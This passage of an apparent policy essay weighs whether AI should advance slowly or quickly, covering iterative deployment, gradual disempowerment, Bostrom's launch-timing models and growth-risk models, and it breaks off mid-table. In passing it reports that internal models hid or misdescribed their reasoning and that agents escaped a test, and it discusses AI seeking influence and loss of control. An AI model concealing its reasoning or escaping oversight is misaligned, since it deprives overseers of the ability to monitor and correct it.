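A series of uneventful releases can also give false comfort. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show how this happens when harms are rare and extreme. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, and an unsafe one has a 5% chance of causing a disaster at each release. Ten releases without a disaster raise the chance that it is safe only to 87%. A company that bears little of the harm from a disaster may keep releasing the technology at that level of confidence even though society would rather stop.

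Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a simple tax on development can fail badly in such cases. They recommend letting companies experiment freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator adjusts as she learns more. Their proposal resembles the regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials of new products, that the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up. Altman may be right that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but its safe release is weak evidence about models that can break into computer systems, which GPT-2 could not do.

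Releases may also come faster than people can learn from them. Dividing progress into smaller steps doesn't solve this, because AI still advances just as far in the time it takes to find and correct each problem. Smaller steps make a lesson from one model more likely to apply to the next, but people get more time to learn it only if progress slows.

According to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Her sources also say that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or described it deceptively, so developers may learn less from watching each new model. Companies could respond by spacing out their releases, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could have that effect.

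Some harms take years to appear, even if a company watches closely for them. If children who do all their writing with AI never learn to construct an argument, this may not become obvious until they are adults. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that appear only after a technology has been widely used for a long time. Neither a brief mass release nor a long trial with a few users would reveal them.

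Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that early release lets people discover slow harms sooner, while the systems are still weak. This works if weak and strong systems cause the same kind of harm, and if people notice it. OpenAI predicted in *AI progress and recommendations* that daily life would feel surprisingly constant despite rapid advances in AI capability. If that is right, people could use AI for years without realising how much they needed to adapt.

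### Models that the public never uses

Iterative deployment prepares society best if the public models are close to the most capable ones that companies have built. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

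Some people at the AI companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. If the companies don't release their best models, schools, hospitals and legislatures will be adapting to older systems while the developers use much stronger ones.

Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from its misuse, but if the company later releases it or a thief copies it, everyone else faces several generations of progress at once, much as they would after a compute overhang. Withholding a model also does little to prevent loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

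Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). However, two weeks gives outsiders almost no time to adapt.

Companies could tell the public more about models they don't release. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives some of OpenAI's internal measurements and proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is also bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, to evaluate its models. These steps could warn governments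 of a coming jump in capabilities, but they can't give hospitals or schools the practical experience that a release would.

### Releases that nobody can take back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it, correct it or withdraw it. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy can keep running it and try to remove its safeguards. In the ten-year example above, being able to withdraw the technology raises the value of an immediate full release from 20 to 74. The case for releasing early is therefore much stronger when the company controls the weights. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave it nine months to look for misuse, but once it had published the full model in November 2019, it could not have recalled it even if its fears had proved correct.

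In its 2023 statement, OpenAI argued that wide access, including through open models, would lead to more and better research and spread power more widely. A cautious developer could get some of both benefits by first offering a model on its own computers and publishing the weights only after a long period of use.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo all the effects of its release. Customers may have come to depend on it, and rivals will have seen what is possible. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, many more companies may soon offer an ability that only a few can afford to offer now, and some of them will take fewer precautions.

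## The case that slow progress makes gradual erosion worse

Iterative deployment relies on people noticing what each release changes, but some changes may be too small for anyone to notice or oppose. A town council might let an AI system write its minutes one year, draft its budget the next and propose its planning decisions the year after. No single step would be worth opposing, yet the councillors could end up approving plans that none of them could have drawn up or properly checked. If whole societies lose influence in this way, slowing AI down might only make the loss harder to see.

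Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a detailed account of such a loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their name for gradual erosion. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to run, and that AI could remove this need bit by bit without any system having to rebel. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that he sees a high risk of gradual disempowerment even if every system does exactly what it is told.

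### Why institutions depend on people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and the share of output that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. Companies grow and ship coffee because people will pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they earn wages. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI may eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than a person. Wages would then disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

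Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI even if their managers disliked it, since a firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Expectations could also speed up the shift to AI. If students think AI will soon do the work of translators, fewer of them will train as translators, and employers will then need AI sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while AI systems direct more and more of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified projection in the paper, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who tracked wages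 for signs of trouble would see them rising until late in the process.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. The same could be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police.

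Cultures have needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Such an ideology could survive if AI systems wrote, spread and read much of what a culture produces. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an outside review of the paper, praises this argument in particular. An early example that did little harm is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

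A remedy in one area may weaken people's position in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would have less leverage over the government because it would be supporting them instead of depending on their taxes.

This argument may overstate how much of people's influence comes from being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voting rights last only as long as governments need public cooperation. No society has tested this claim, because every government so far has needed many people to work for it.

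### What these accounts claim about speed

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". If so, slow progress doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't follow that slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress. Where their paper discusses pace, it mostly treats speed as a problem. AI may change faster than regulators can adapt. Societies also need time to develop what the paper calls cultural antibodies, such as people's learned suspicion of spam, and faster cultural change would leave less time for this.

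In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more violent ending. Under her accumulative hypothesis, the smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission is trivial. Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack cuts power across three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow. Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* they may run smoothly while ignoring people. Speed is also partly to blame in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too fast for workers to move into new ones.

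Christiano gave an earlier version of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of the essay concerns the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Trial and error can show which messages persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but it can't show whether that candidate would help create the society that person wants. AI would make people much better at pursuing measurable goals. Police forces, for example, might lower the number of reported crimes, first by preventing crime and later by suppressing complaints. For a while people could notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to correct.

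Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. But he wrote that these problems are worse when progress is relatively fast.

In the discussion under the essay, Christiano added that the whole period of erosion could look quite brief to an onlooker. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a society could stay half in control for long. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI systems would use them to reverse the damage and build better ones, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would soon lose nearly everything else. In his view, the pace of erosion matters less than whether trustworthy AI arrives before people lose the ability to use it.

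"Gradual" erosion can also be fast by historical standards. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, and places most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. People could therefore lose control without any decisive moment, even while technology is changing very rapidly.

### How slow change could hide the loss

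None of these three works makes the stronger claim that slower progress would make erosion worse. A case for it has to begin with how people judge change. Suppose a hospital hands another 2% of its diagnoses to AI each year and compares the results with the previous year's. Every annual review could be favourable. After 25 years AI would be making half the diagnoses, and doctors hired the year before would regard 48% as normal. If the hospital had proposed the whole change in one year, the doctors might well have demanded a trial, a fallback plan and a say in the decision.

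Slow losses also produce fewer events that force a response. When a factory closes and 2,000 people lose their jobs, reporters and politicians turn up. If 2,000 offices each decide not to replace a clerk who retires, the same number of jobs disappear, but nobody has anything to protest against. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which deals with AI systems that seek influence for themselves, argues that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never get a medium-sized one that would shock them into wider action. Slower progress gives developers more time for such fixes, so it could prevent the accidents that would have served as warnings.

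Slow change also gives people more time to become dependent on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that each decision to rely on AI can make sense by itself while making independent action slightly harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation may keep both the legal right to switch a system off and physical access to the switch, but be unable to use either because it has no other way to do the system's work.

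A longer transition could cause more expertise to be lost. If the hospital handed all its diagnoses to AI over five years, most of the doctors who used to make them would still be of working age. If it took 40 years, almost all of them would have retired, and medical schools might have stopped teaching the skill. This seems the most convincing reason to fear slow progress, because it applies even if everyone is paying attention. But a slow transition also leaves more time to prepare. The hospital could have some doctors diagnose without AI every month, and test whether it could manage a week with the system switched off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions for this purpose.

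### A model of loss and repair

A small model, offered purely as an illustration, shows when slowness helps and when it hurts. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over their institutions. AI pushes influence away at v points a year, and institutions restore a fraction r of the accumulated loss each year, for example by passing laws or rebuilding skills. If x is the loss so far, then

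dx/dt = v − rx.

The loss after T years is (v/r)(1 − e^(−rT)), which levels off at v/r. Halving the speed halves that limit. With r at 10% a year, a push of 1 point a year takes away at most 10 points, however long it lasts.

Institutions might instead respond only when the push is fast enough to alarm people, say above 2 points a year, or they might never respond. The table shows the loss at the end of the push in each case. In every row AI pushes away 60 points in total, so the rows differ only in speed.

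| Speed of the push | Institutions always repair | Institutions repair only if the push exceeds 2 points a year | Institutions never repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year for 60 years | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 points a year for 20 years | 26 | 26 | 60 |
| 6 points a year for 10 years | 38 | 38 | 60 |
| 60 points in one year | 57 | 57 | 60 |

If institutions always repair the damage, slower progress is safer. If they never do, speed doesn't change the total loss, although a slower loss lets people keep most of their influence for more years. Only the middle case supports the claim that slow progress is worse, and even there the fastest progress does almost as much damage as the slowest. The best speed in that case is just high enough to provoke a response. Someone who believes in the middle case therefore has no reason to want AI to advance as fast as possible, and would do more good by finding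 ways to alarm people at a lower speed.

The middle case also assumes that people react to how fast they are losing influence. They might react instead to how much they have lost. Suppose institutions start repairing the loss once it reaches 15 points in total. A push of 1 point a year then stalls at about 15 points, because repair at that level is faster than the push. A push of 6 points a year reaches about 39 points within ten years, so slower progress is again safer.

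The argument that slow progress is dangerous therefore depends heavily on whether people compare the present with last year or with a more distant past. People who rely on memory tend to compare it with last year, but written records let them look further back. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of economic output that go to workers and to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much popular content people still create, and how complicated laws have become. A government that published these figures every year could use a single chart to show voters a loss that had built up over 30 years.

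The model leaves out an idea central to *Gradual Disempowerment*, that losing influence makes it harder to win back. Suppose the share of lost influence that people recover each year falls in proportion to the influence they still have. Repair then peaks at 2.5 points a year, when people have lost half their influence, and slows as they lose more. With a push of 1 point a year, the loss settles at about 11 points. If the push stays above 2.5 points a year, the loss keeps growing because repair can't keep up. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses reinforce one another, this is a reason to go slowly, provided that institutions respond to small losses at all.

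Researchers could tell these cases apart by comparing towns or professions that lost similar amounts of influence at different speeds. If people respond to speed, protests and new laws should follow sudden losses and be rare after slow ones of the same size. If people respond to the total, slow losses should also provoke action, but later. Researchers could also measure how much influence returns once the push stops. If institutions repair 10% of the remaining loss each year, half the original loss would disappear in about seven years. If none returns, institutions are not repairing the damage, and a slower push would have caused the same total loss.

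### Whether people would fight back

In their accounts of gradual erosion, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe many ways in which one loss leads to another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they leave out most of the reactions that would slow the process, such as social movements and people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict.

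This is a little unfair to both papers, since *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses protest and explains why automated policing might defeat it. But the general point is sound, because an account that contains only reinforcing effects will end in disaster at almost any speed of progress. Jedlička also thinks people may react to what they expect AI to do, much as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. People who act on forecasts don't need to wait for a loss to become large or sudden.

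In an essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord say they expect a slow takeoff to make people more alert. They think concern about AI would spread through society, perhaps until it matched or exceeded support for work on climate change. People might then do hundreds of times more safety work than had ever been done before. They conclude that people should generally push for a slow takeoff. But their essay is about keeping advanced AI safe, and the same public concern might not extend to AI's effects on office jobs or local councils.

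Climate change shows that people can notice a slow harm and still repair it too slowly. No single year's warming would alarm many people, but scientists measured temperatures and carbon dioxide for decades, which allowed people to respond to the total change with mass movements, laws and international treaties. Even so, global emissions kept rising for many years after governments had agreed that there was a problem.

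The 2026 calls to pace AI fit the idea of a speed threshold better. They followed a sharp acceleration in AI research, and Amodei's came after a break-in by AI agents. However, the main fear was losing control of AI systems, and nobody knows whether a similar acceleration in office automation would have caused the same alarm.

### Evidence from work

The best-studied recent shock to local jobs came from trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, when imports from China were rising quickly. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The economists attributed about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment to competition from Chinese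 imports.

Their follow-up, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), found that the surge levelled off around 2010 but that the hardest-hit places still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. Recovery at 10% a year would have undone almost 60% of the damage in nine years, so the actual recovery was evidently much weaker. This counts against the idea that a fast, visible loss reliably brings an effective response. The United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. However, the studies don't show that a slower shock of the same size would have done less harm. Losing work is also only part of losing influence, since people who lost their jobs kept their votes.

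British industrialisation is a slower example. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen combined estimates showing that between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 37% while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages later began to rise along with output. Many urban working men gained the vote in 1867, and trade unions gained firmer legal protection in 1871.

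British workers did gain influence after a slow and unequal transformation, although many who suffered through its early decades didn't live to see it. Slow change therefore doesn't always lead to permanent loss. But employers still needed workers' labor, and the state still needed their taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove those sources of influence, so the example can't show that people would recover from AI in the same way.

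A slow loss like that of the 2,000 clerks would be harder to see than either of these, because a graduate whom nobody hires can't identify the job that disappeared. Statisticians could still look for the loss by comparing total employment with its earlier trend. But they couldn't tell from the comparison whether AI or something else, such as higher interest rates, had caused the gap.

### Evidence from social media and the use of AI

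Social media is a precedent for a technology that may change people a little with each use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use it in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* to explain why harms that build up over time get less attention than disasters. Others can inspect the text of a chatbot's dangerous answer, but a user's slow loss of confidence leaves no such record. Causes are also hard to establish. If someone becomes lonelier while using an AI companion, the companion may be the cause, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Researchers must also decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline.

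Some studies of social media have nevertheless found effects that build on themselves. Li and colleagues cite research in which users who won approval for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. Other effects differ from person to person. In a study of adolescents, heavier use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little or no difference for the rest, and an average would have hidden both patterns. Li and colleagues stress that the comparison with social media suggests what to look for in AI but does not prove that repeated use is harmful.

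Social media is also ambiguous evidence about speed. People formed habits long before they agreed on the harms, which supports the fear of slow erosion. But social media spread across much of the world in little more than a decade, so it could equally have moved too fast for parents, schools and legislators. Some of its effects have proved reversible. For example, YouTube's recommendation system originally maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback. YouTube could do this because it still controlled the system and its engineers understood what they wanted to change. Institutions that have relied on AI for decades may lack that control and understanding.

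Direct evidence on AI is still thin. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) notes that few studies have examined gradual AI risks in individual people. It reports that people who have had AI help give up sooner and do worse when they have to work alone, and presents this as evidence for gradual disempowerment. Individuals losing skills is far from a society losing control over its institutions, but people can measure the loss of skill early, even when it is gradual. For example, a school that tested its pupils without AI every year and kept the results would see a decline whether it took two years or twenty.

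## The case that waiting has dangers and costs of its own

Slow progress also has dangers unrelated to influence. About 62 million people die every year, and very capable AI might one day prevent most of those deaths. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible during any delay. These facts support two separate arguments against waiting. The first is based on the years of life that people alive today could gain or lose. The second is based only on whether humanity survives, and it can justify a much longer wait.

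### Years of life for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids dying in surgery but soon dies of the disease. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than the usual one with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die within decades even if superintelligence is never built.

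He starts with a simple sum. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Suppose superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it gives people more expected years than never launching when

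(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The break-even risk depends heavily on how much people would gain from superintelligence. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. The result also depends on how people value the distant future. If a year of life counts for 3% less for each year further in the future it falls, Bostrom's formulas give a break-even risk of 44%, or 72% if life after the launch is also twice as good. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most people who want to slow AI down are asking for a delay.

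### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe at launch by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. Starting from a 50% risk, it gives these results:

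| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, a year's wait lowers it from 50% to 49.5%, but one person in 40 dies in the meantime, so a person's chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 50% to 49.3%. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the risk falls from 50% to 0.5% in two years. A third year could lower it by at most another half a percentage point, and another one in 40 people would die. Long waits make sense at rates between these, when research keeps producing worthwhile gains for years.

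But the case for launching early when safety progress is slow is fragile. With the same 3% discount on future years, the best wait in the top row of the table rises from zero to 29 years, because a 50% risk is now above the break-even level of 44%. The best wait in the 10% row rises only from 9.4 to 11.3 years. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so it is unclear which row applies.

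The best launch date also depends on a person's age. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with nine years left to live does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 70 years left should prefer to wait about 14 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would launch sooner.

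### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker forerunners. Once they have the system itself, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then slower gains. In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of a few months to a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. Because a month of research achieves more at that stage, hurrying through the earlier stages can make sense.

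He also argues that developers should test the system repeatedly instead of fixing the length of the pause in advance, and should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests in his model can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can't reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, they improve the expected outcome, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

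Amodei wants to slow down before AI models reach critical levels of capability, while Bostrom would mostly pause afterwards. Bostrom's plan assumes that a system is safe to hold until it is launched, and his models of the risk place the catastrophe at launch. But OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 without anyone launching them. If a much more capable system could also escape during the pause, developers would need to slow down before building it.

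A badly designed pause could also do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move into military programmes with less public oversight. A pause could also create a compute overhang, become permanent, or lead governments to build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use some of its lead for safety work, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

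He gives no probabilities for these failures and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

### Whose lives count

The 97% figure comes from counting only people alive now. Bostrom adopts this restriction to see what follows from it, and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. His calculation therefore treats human extinction as no worse than the early deaths of everyone now alive. Many people would disagree even if they gave little thought to the distant future, because they want their children to have children and their communities to outlast them. The calculation also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

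Counting future generations leads to a very different priority. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that each year's delay in developing advanced technology loses an enormous amount of potential well-being, because a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support vast numbers of happy lives. But such a civilisation could last billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of its value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that people who want the most well-being overall should try to make technological development as safe as possible, even if that slows it down.

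The two papers address different questions, so they are consistent. Anyone who gives future generations even modest weight will want to wait longer than is optimal in the 2026 models. For example, someone who valued humanity's survival as much as all the extra years that people now alive could gain would accept only a risk far below 97%.

People might also live much longer without superintelligence. If medicine cut the yearly death rate by 90%, the best wait in the 10% row of the table would rise from about 9 years to 32. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a long postponement, even if people were only confident that the treatments were coming. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and reach billions of people. The same delays would apply to some extent after a launch, so superintelligence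 might save fewer of today's oldest people than the model assumes.

### Dangers that build up while waiting

The argument from survival ignores how long individuals live and asks when a launch would give humanity the best chance. Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarises, weighs the risk of the launch against the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If h is the background hazard and s(T) is the chance that a launch at time T succeeds, the chance of a good outcome is

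e^(−hT) × s(T).

This is highest when the proportional growth rate of s equals h. People should therefore wait as long as the chance of success grows each year by a percentage larger than the annual background hazard. Suppose the risk at launch is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a 10% improvement. When the risk is down to 5%, another year raises the chance of success from 95% to 95.5%, an improvement of only about 0.5%.

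With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait depends on the background hazard as follows:

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 103 years | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% |

Bostrom's rule for present lives is almost the same, but its background hazard is the 2.5% chance that an average person dies in a given year. Because of this hazard, following the rule means waiting only nine years and accepting a 19% risk.

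The top row roughly matches the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that together these have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, so natural dangers are almost no reason to hurry.

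Human-made dangers are much larger. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 1 in 30, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. The pandemic figure averages about 0.03% a year, roughly one-thirtieth of McAleese's guess at how much a year of alignment research reduces risk. Waiting is worthwhile if that guess is anywhere near right, but if alignment research has stalled, even these smaller dangers could make waiting harmful.

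Ord estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10, higher than for any other single danger. AI may also make the other dangers worse. Bostrom lists several ways systems just short of AGI could do this, including the spread of bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and political instability that leads to war. He concludes that any pause at that stage should be fairly short. In the table, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% cuts the best wait from 38 years to 17.

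But this treats the background hazard as something people can escape only by launching superintelligence. Slowing research can't make asteroid strikes rarer, but governments and companies can restrict a dangerous AI model or stop making stronger ones. If capability growth raises the hazard, slowing that growth keeps the hazard lower. Hurrying to build a stronger AI as protection against weaker ones makes sense only if people can trust the stronger one.

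### Growing out of danger

Binder's model keeps the background hazard constant, but that hazard could change as societies become richer. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra luxury and have more reason to spend money on staying alive. If societies behave this way, danger first rises with economic growth and later falls. Faster growth would then mean greater danger each year but, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, fewer dangerous years.

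In a 2024 paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that leaves out policy. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe before it reaches safety. If this stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the total is about 9.5%. If progress stops partway, the yearly risk continues indefinitely, and the total reaches 86% after 1,000 years. If there is no safe stage ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so in this model going faster never makes survival less likely.

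They then let a planner decide how much consumption to give up for safety. In their model,

yearly risk = δ̄A^α x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows, and δ̄, α and β are constants. At first she allows everything and the risk rises. As people grow richer, she gives up a growing share of consumption, and the risk starts to fall.

The risk falls fast enough for lasting survival to be possible only if each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an additional dollar by more than half. It must also be possible to lower the risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety while holding consumption constant. Otherwise, only giving up consumption entirely could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

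Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with 2% growth and a current risk of catastrophe of 0.1% a year. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. That benefit would disappear if the sudden advance added a risk of just over 1%, for instance by leaving too little time to test new AI systems.

### When faster growth doesn't help

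These results concern state hazard, which builds up with time. For step hazard, which comes with each advance, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has an ambiguous effect. Going faster raises the total risk only if the yearly risk grows by a larger factor than the pace. If a century of progress happens in a decade, for example, the yearly risk must grow more than tenfold for the total to rise. People who worry about response lags are in effect claiming that AI meets this condition.

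In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, good policy makes speed less harmful because one safety measure can protect against several new dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for germs, for example, costs the same however many laboratories are doing risky experiments. But other protections can't be shared, such as the safety equipment each laboratory needs, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model overstates how much sharing is possible.

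The argument also depends on all technologies speeding up together, including those that keep people safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, which turns a survivable future into one where catastrophe is certain. AI may be closer to this example than to their main model, because it could help scientists design vaccines but can't do much to speed up treaty negotiations.

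Richer societies must also actually buy more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman pointed out that fear of being conquered can lead states to build dangerous technology no matter how much their citizens consume. The United States and China are both rich enough to be careful, yet they are competing over AI, which suggests he is right.

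The philosopher David Thorstad also objects that danger in Aschenbrenner's original model comes from consumption, while the worst dangers plausibly come from technology (Harris 2023, *Summary: High risk, low reward*). People could consume much less and still know how to make a deadly virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which danger depends on the level of technology, answers this objection. The answer is only partial, because the planner still reduces danger by giving up consumption, and a government can't always remove a threat from another country's laboratories by spending money.

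Economists who model AI separately from other technology can reach the opposite conclusion about speed. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI that could replace all human labour, and might prefer not to build such AI if some of the risk remained. This result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit as people consume more. The growth models can explain why rich societies would buy safety only if well-being does have a limit, so anyone who accepts those models has less reason to gamble on AI for greater wealth. Longer lives are a stronger reason to accept the risk. According to Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if it would also lower death rates.

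Stopping all technological progress would not necessarily be safe. In the most recent version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but richer and less safe beyond it. A society could be developing vaccines and clean energy too slowly to minimise risk and AI too quickly, in which case it should speed up the first two and slow the third. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that even several years of favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones could be valuable if transformative AI is close.

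## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the speed that matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, whereas most arguments about pace assume that benefits and harms soon follow the capabilities that make them possible. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy only as people and organisations learned to use them. They accept that AI may become far more capable, but they think its benefits and risks come mainly from how people use it, and that society would therefore have time to adjust even if capabilities grew arbitrarily fast.

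### Four stages of change

They divide technological change into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
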